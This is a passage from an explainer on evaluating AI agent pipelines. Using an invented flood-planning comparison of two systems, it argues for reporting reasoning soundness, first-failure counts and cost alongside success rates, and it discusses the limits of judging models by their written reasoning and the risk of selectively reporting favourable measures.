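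We can estimate how many tasks A and B would solve after each kind of repair. If sound reasoning always led to a working output, A would solve 175 tasks (170 with sound reasoning, plus the 5 it already solves despite unsound reasoning), and B would solve only 131. If instead all the reasoning were sound and the success rate given sound reasoning stayed the same, A would solve 200 × 0.68, or about 135, and B would solve about 182.

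A's developer should therefore begin with the links. A program that checks inputs against what each tool accepts could detect that the flood tool is receiving unconverted rainfall data and reconnect the tool to the conversion step. That would recover up to 40 tasks in A but at most 3 in B. B's developer could try more reasoning effort, clearer tool descriptions or a stronger model. More reasoning effort would probably help A less, because A already reasons well on most tasks.

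The figure of 182 is optimistic, because the tasks B reasons badly about are probably harder in other ways too. The developer can check this by giving B a correct explanation for those 75 tasks and counting how many of its plans then work. If few do, better reasoning alone won't be enough.

Equal totals also don't prove that the systems are equally good. Suppose that both solve 78 of the tasks, each solves 42 that the other fails, and both fail the other 38. The difference is zero, but its interval runs from −9 to +9 points. Until someone makes the repairs, B looks like the better choice because it costs $0.20 per success instead of $0.50 and makes fewer needless calls.

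### Objections, and when one score is enough

One objection to this protocol, supported by strong evidence, is that written reasoning is poor evidence of how a model reached its output. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* measured how relevant each model's reasoning was to the instruction it had to follow. For instructions that require planning, relevance had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02, where 1 would be perfect). The relevance scores came from a model built to rank search results, which can detect whether the reasoning mentions the instruction but not whether the reasoning is good. According to *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), rewarding correct answers in training can improve accuracy without improving the reasoning, although both improved on one set of hard mathematics problems.

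Telling a model how to reason so that its reasoning is easier to grade is also unreliable. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave open reasoning models instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning, and even the best model complied less than 25% of the time.

The protocol does not need the hidden reasoning, however, because the tester grades the model's prose plans and its statements about each step. These show what the model can work out and express, whatever happened inside it. The tester can also check whether the grade is useful by comparing success rates. In the invented example, A succeeds 68% of the time when its statements are sound and 17% when they are not. If the two rates were about the same, the grade would not help predict whether the output works, and the tester should drop it.

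Another objection is that more measures give researchers more chances to report only the favorable ones. If a change has no effect and a researcher tests it on seven independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming one main measure before the test, publishing all the others, and setting a stricter threshold when they run many tests. Larni and colleagues used a stricter threshold in 197 comparisons of English words with random strings, and 25 differences remained significant.

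Reporting a single score still leaves the temptation to pick a favorable one. With Chen and colleagues' data, an advocate of reasoning training could cite the Qwen pair's result under chain of thought, and a critic could cite the same pair's result under Tree of Thoughts. Both numbers would be accurate, but readers with the full table could see that each had been selected.

The most practical objection to reporting both qualities is that users care only about whether the job gets done. This is right when someone is choosing between finished systems and doesn't plan to repair them. One success rate, reported with its uncertainty interval and the cost, is then enough, as long as the test tasks resemble the real ones, the check of the final result is reliable, and all failures do about equal harm. A team choosing a model to turn invoices into database entries might meet these conditions if a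 person reviews every entry.

In flood planning, a plan that stops with an error is much less dangerous than a map that is wrong but looks normal. An agency choosing between systems for this work needs at least a separate count of plans that ran without an error but gave wrong results. A developer trying to improve the system also needs the first-failure counts and the success rate when the reasoning is sound.
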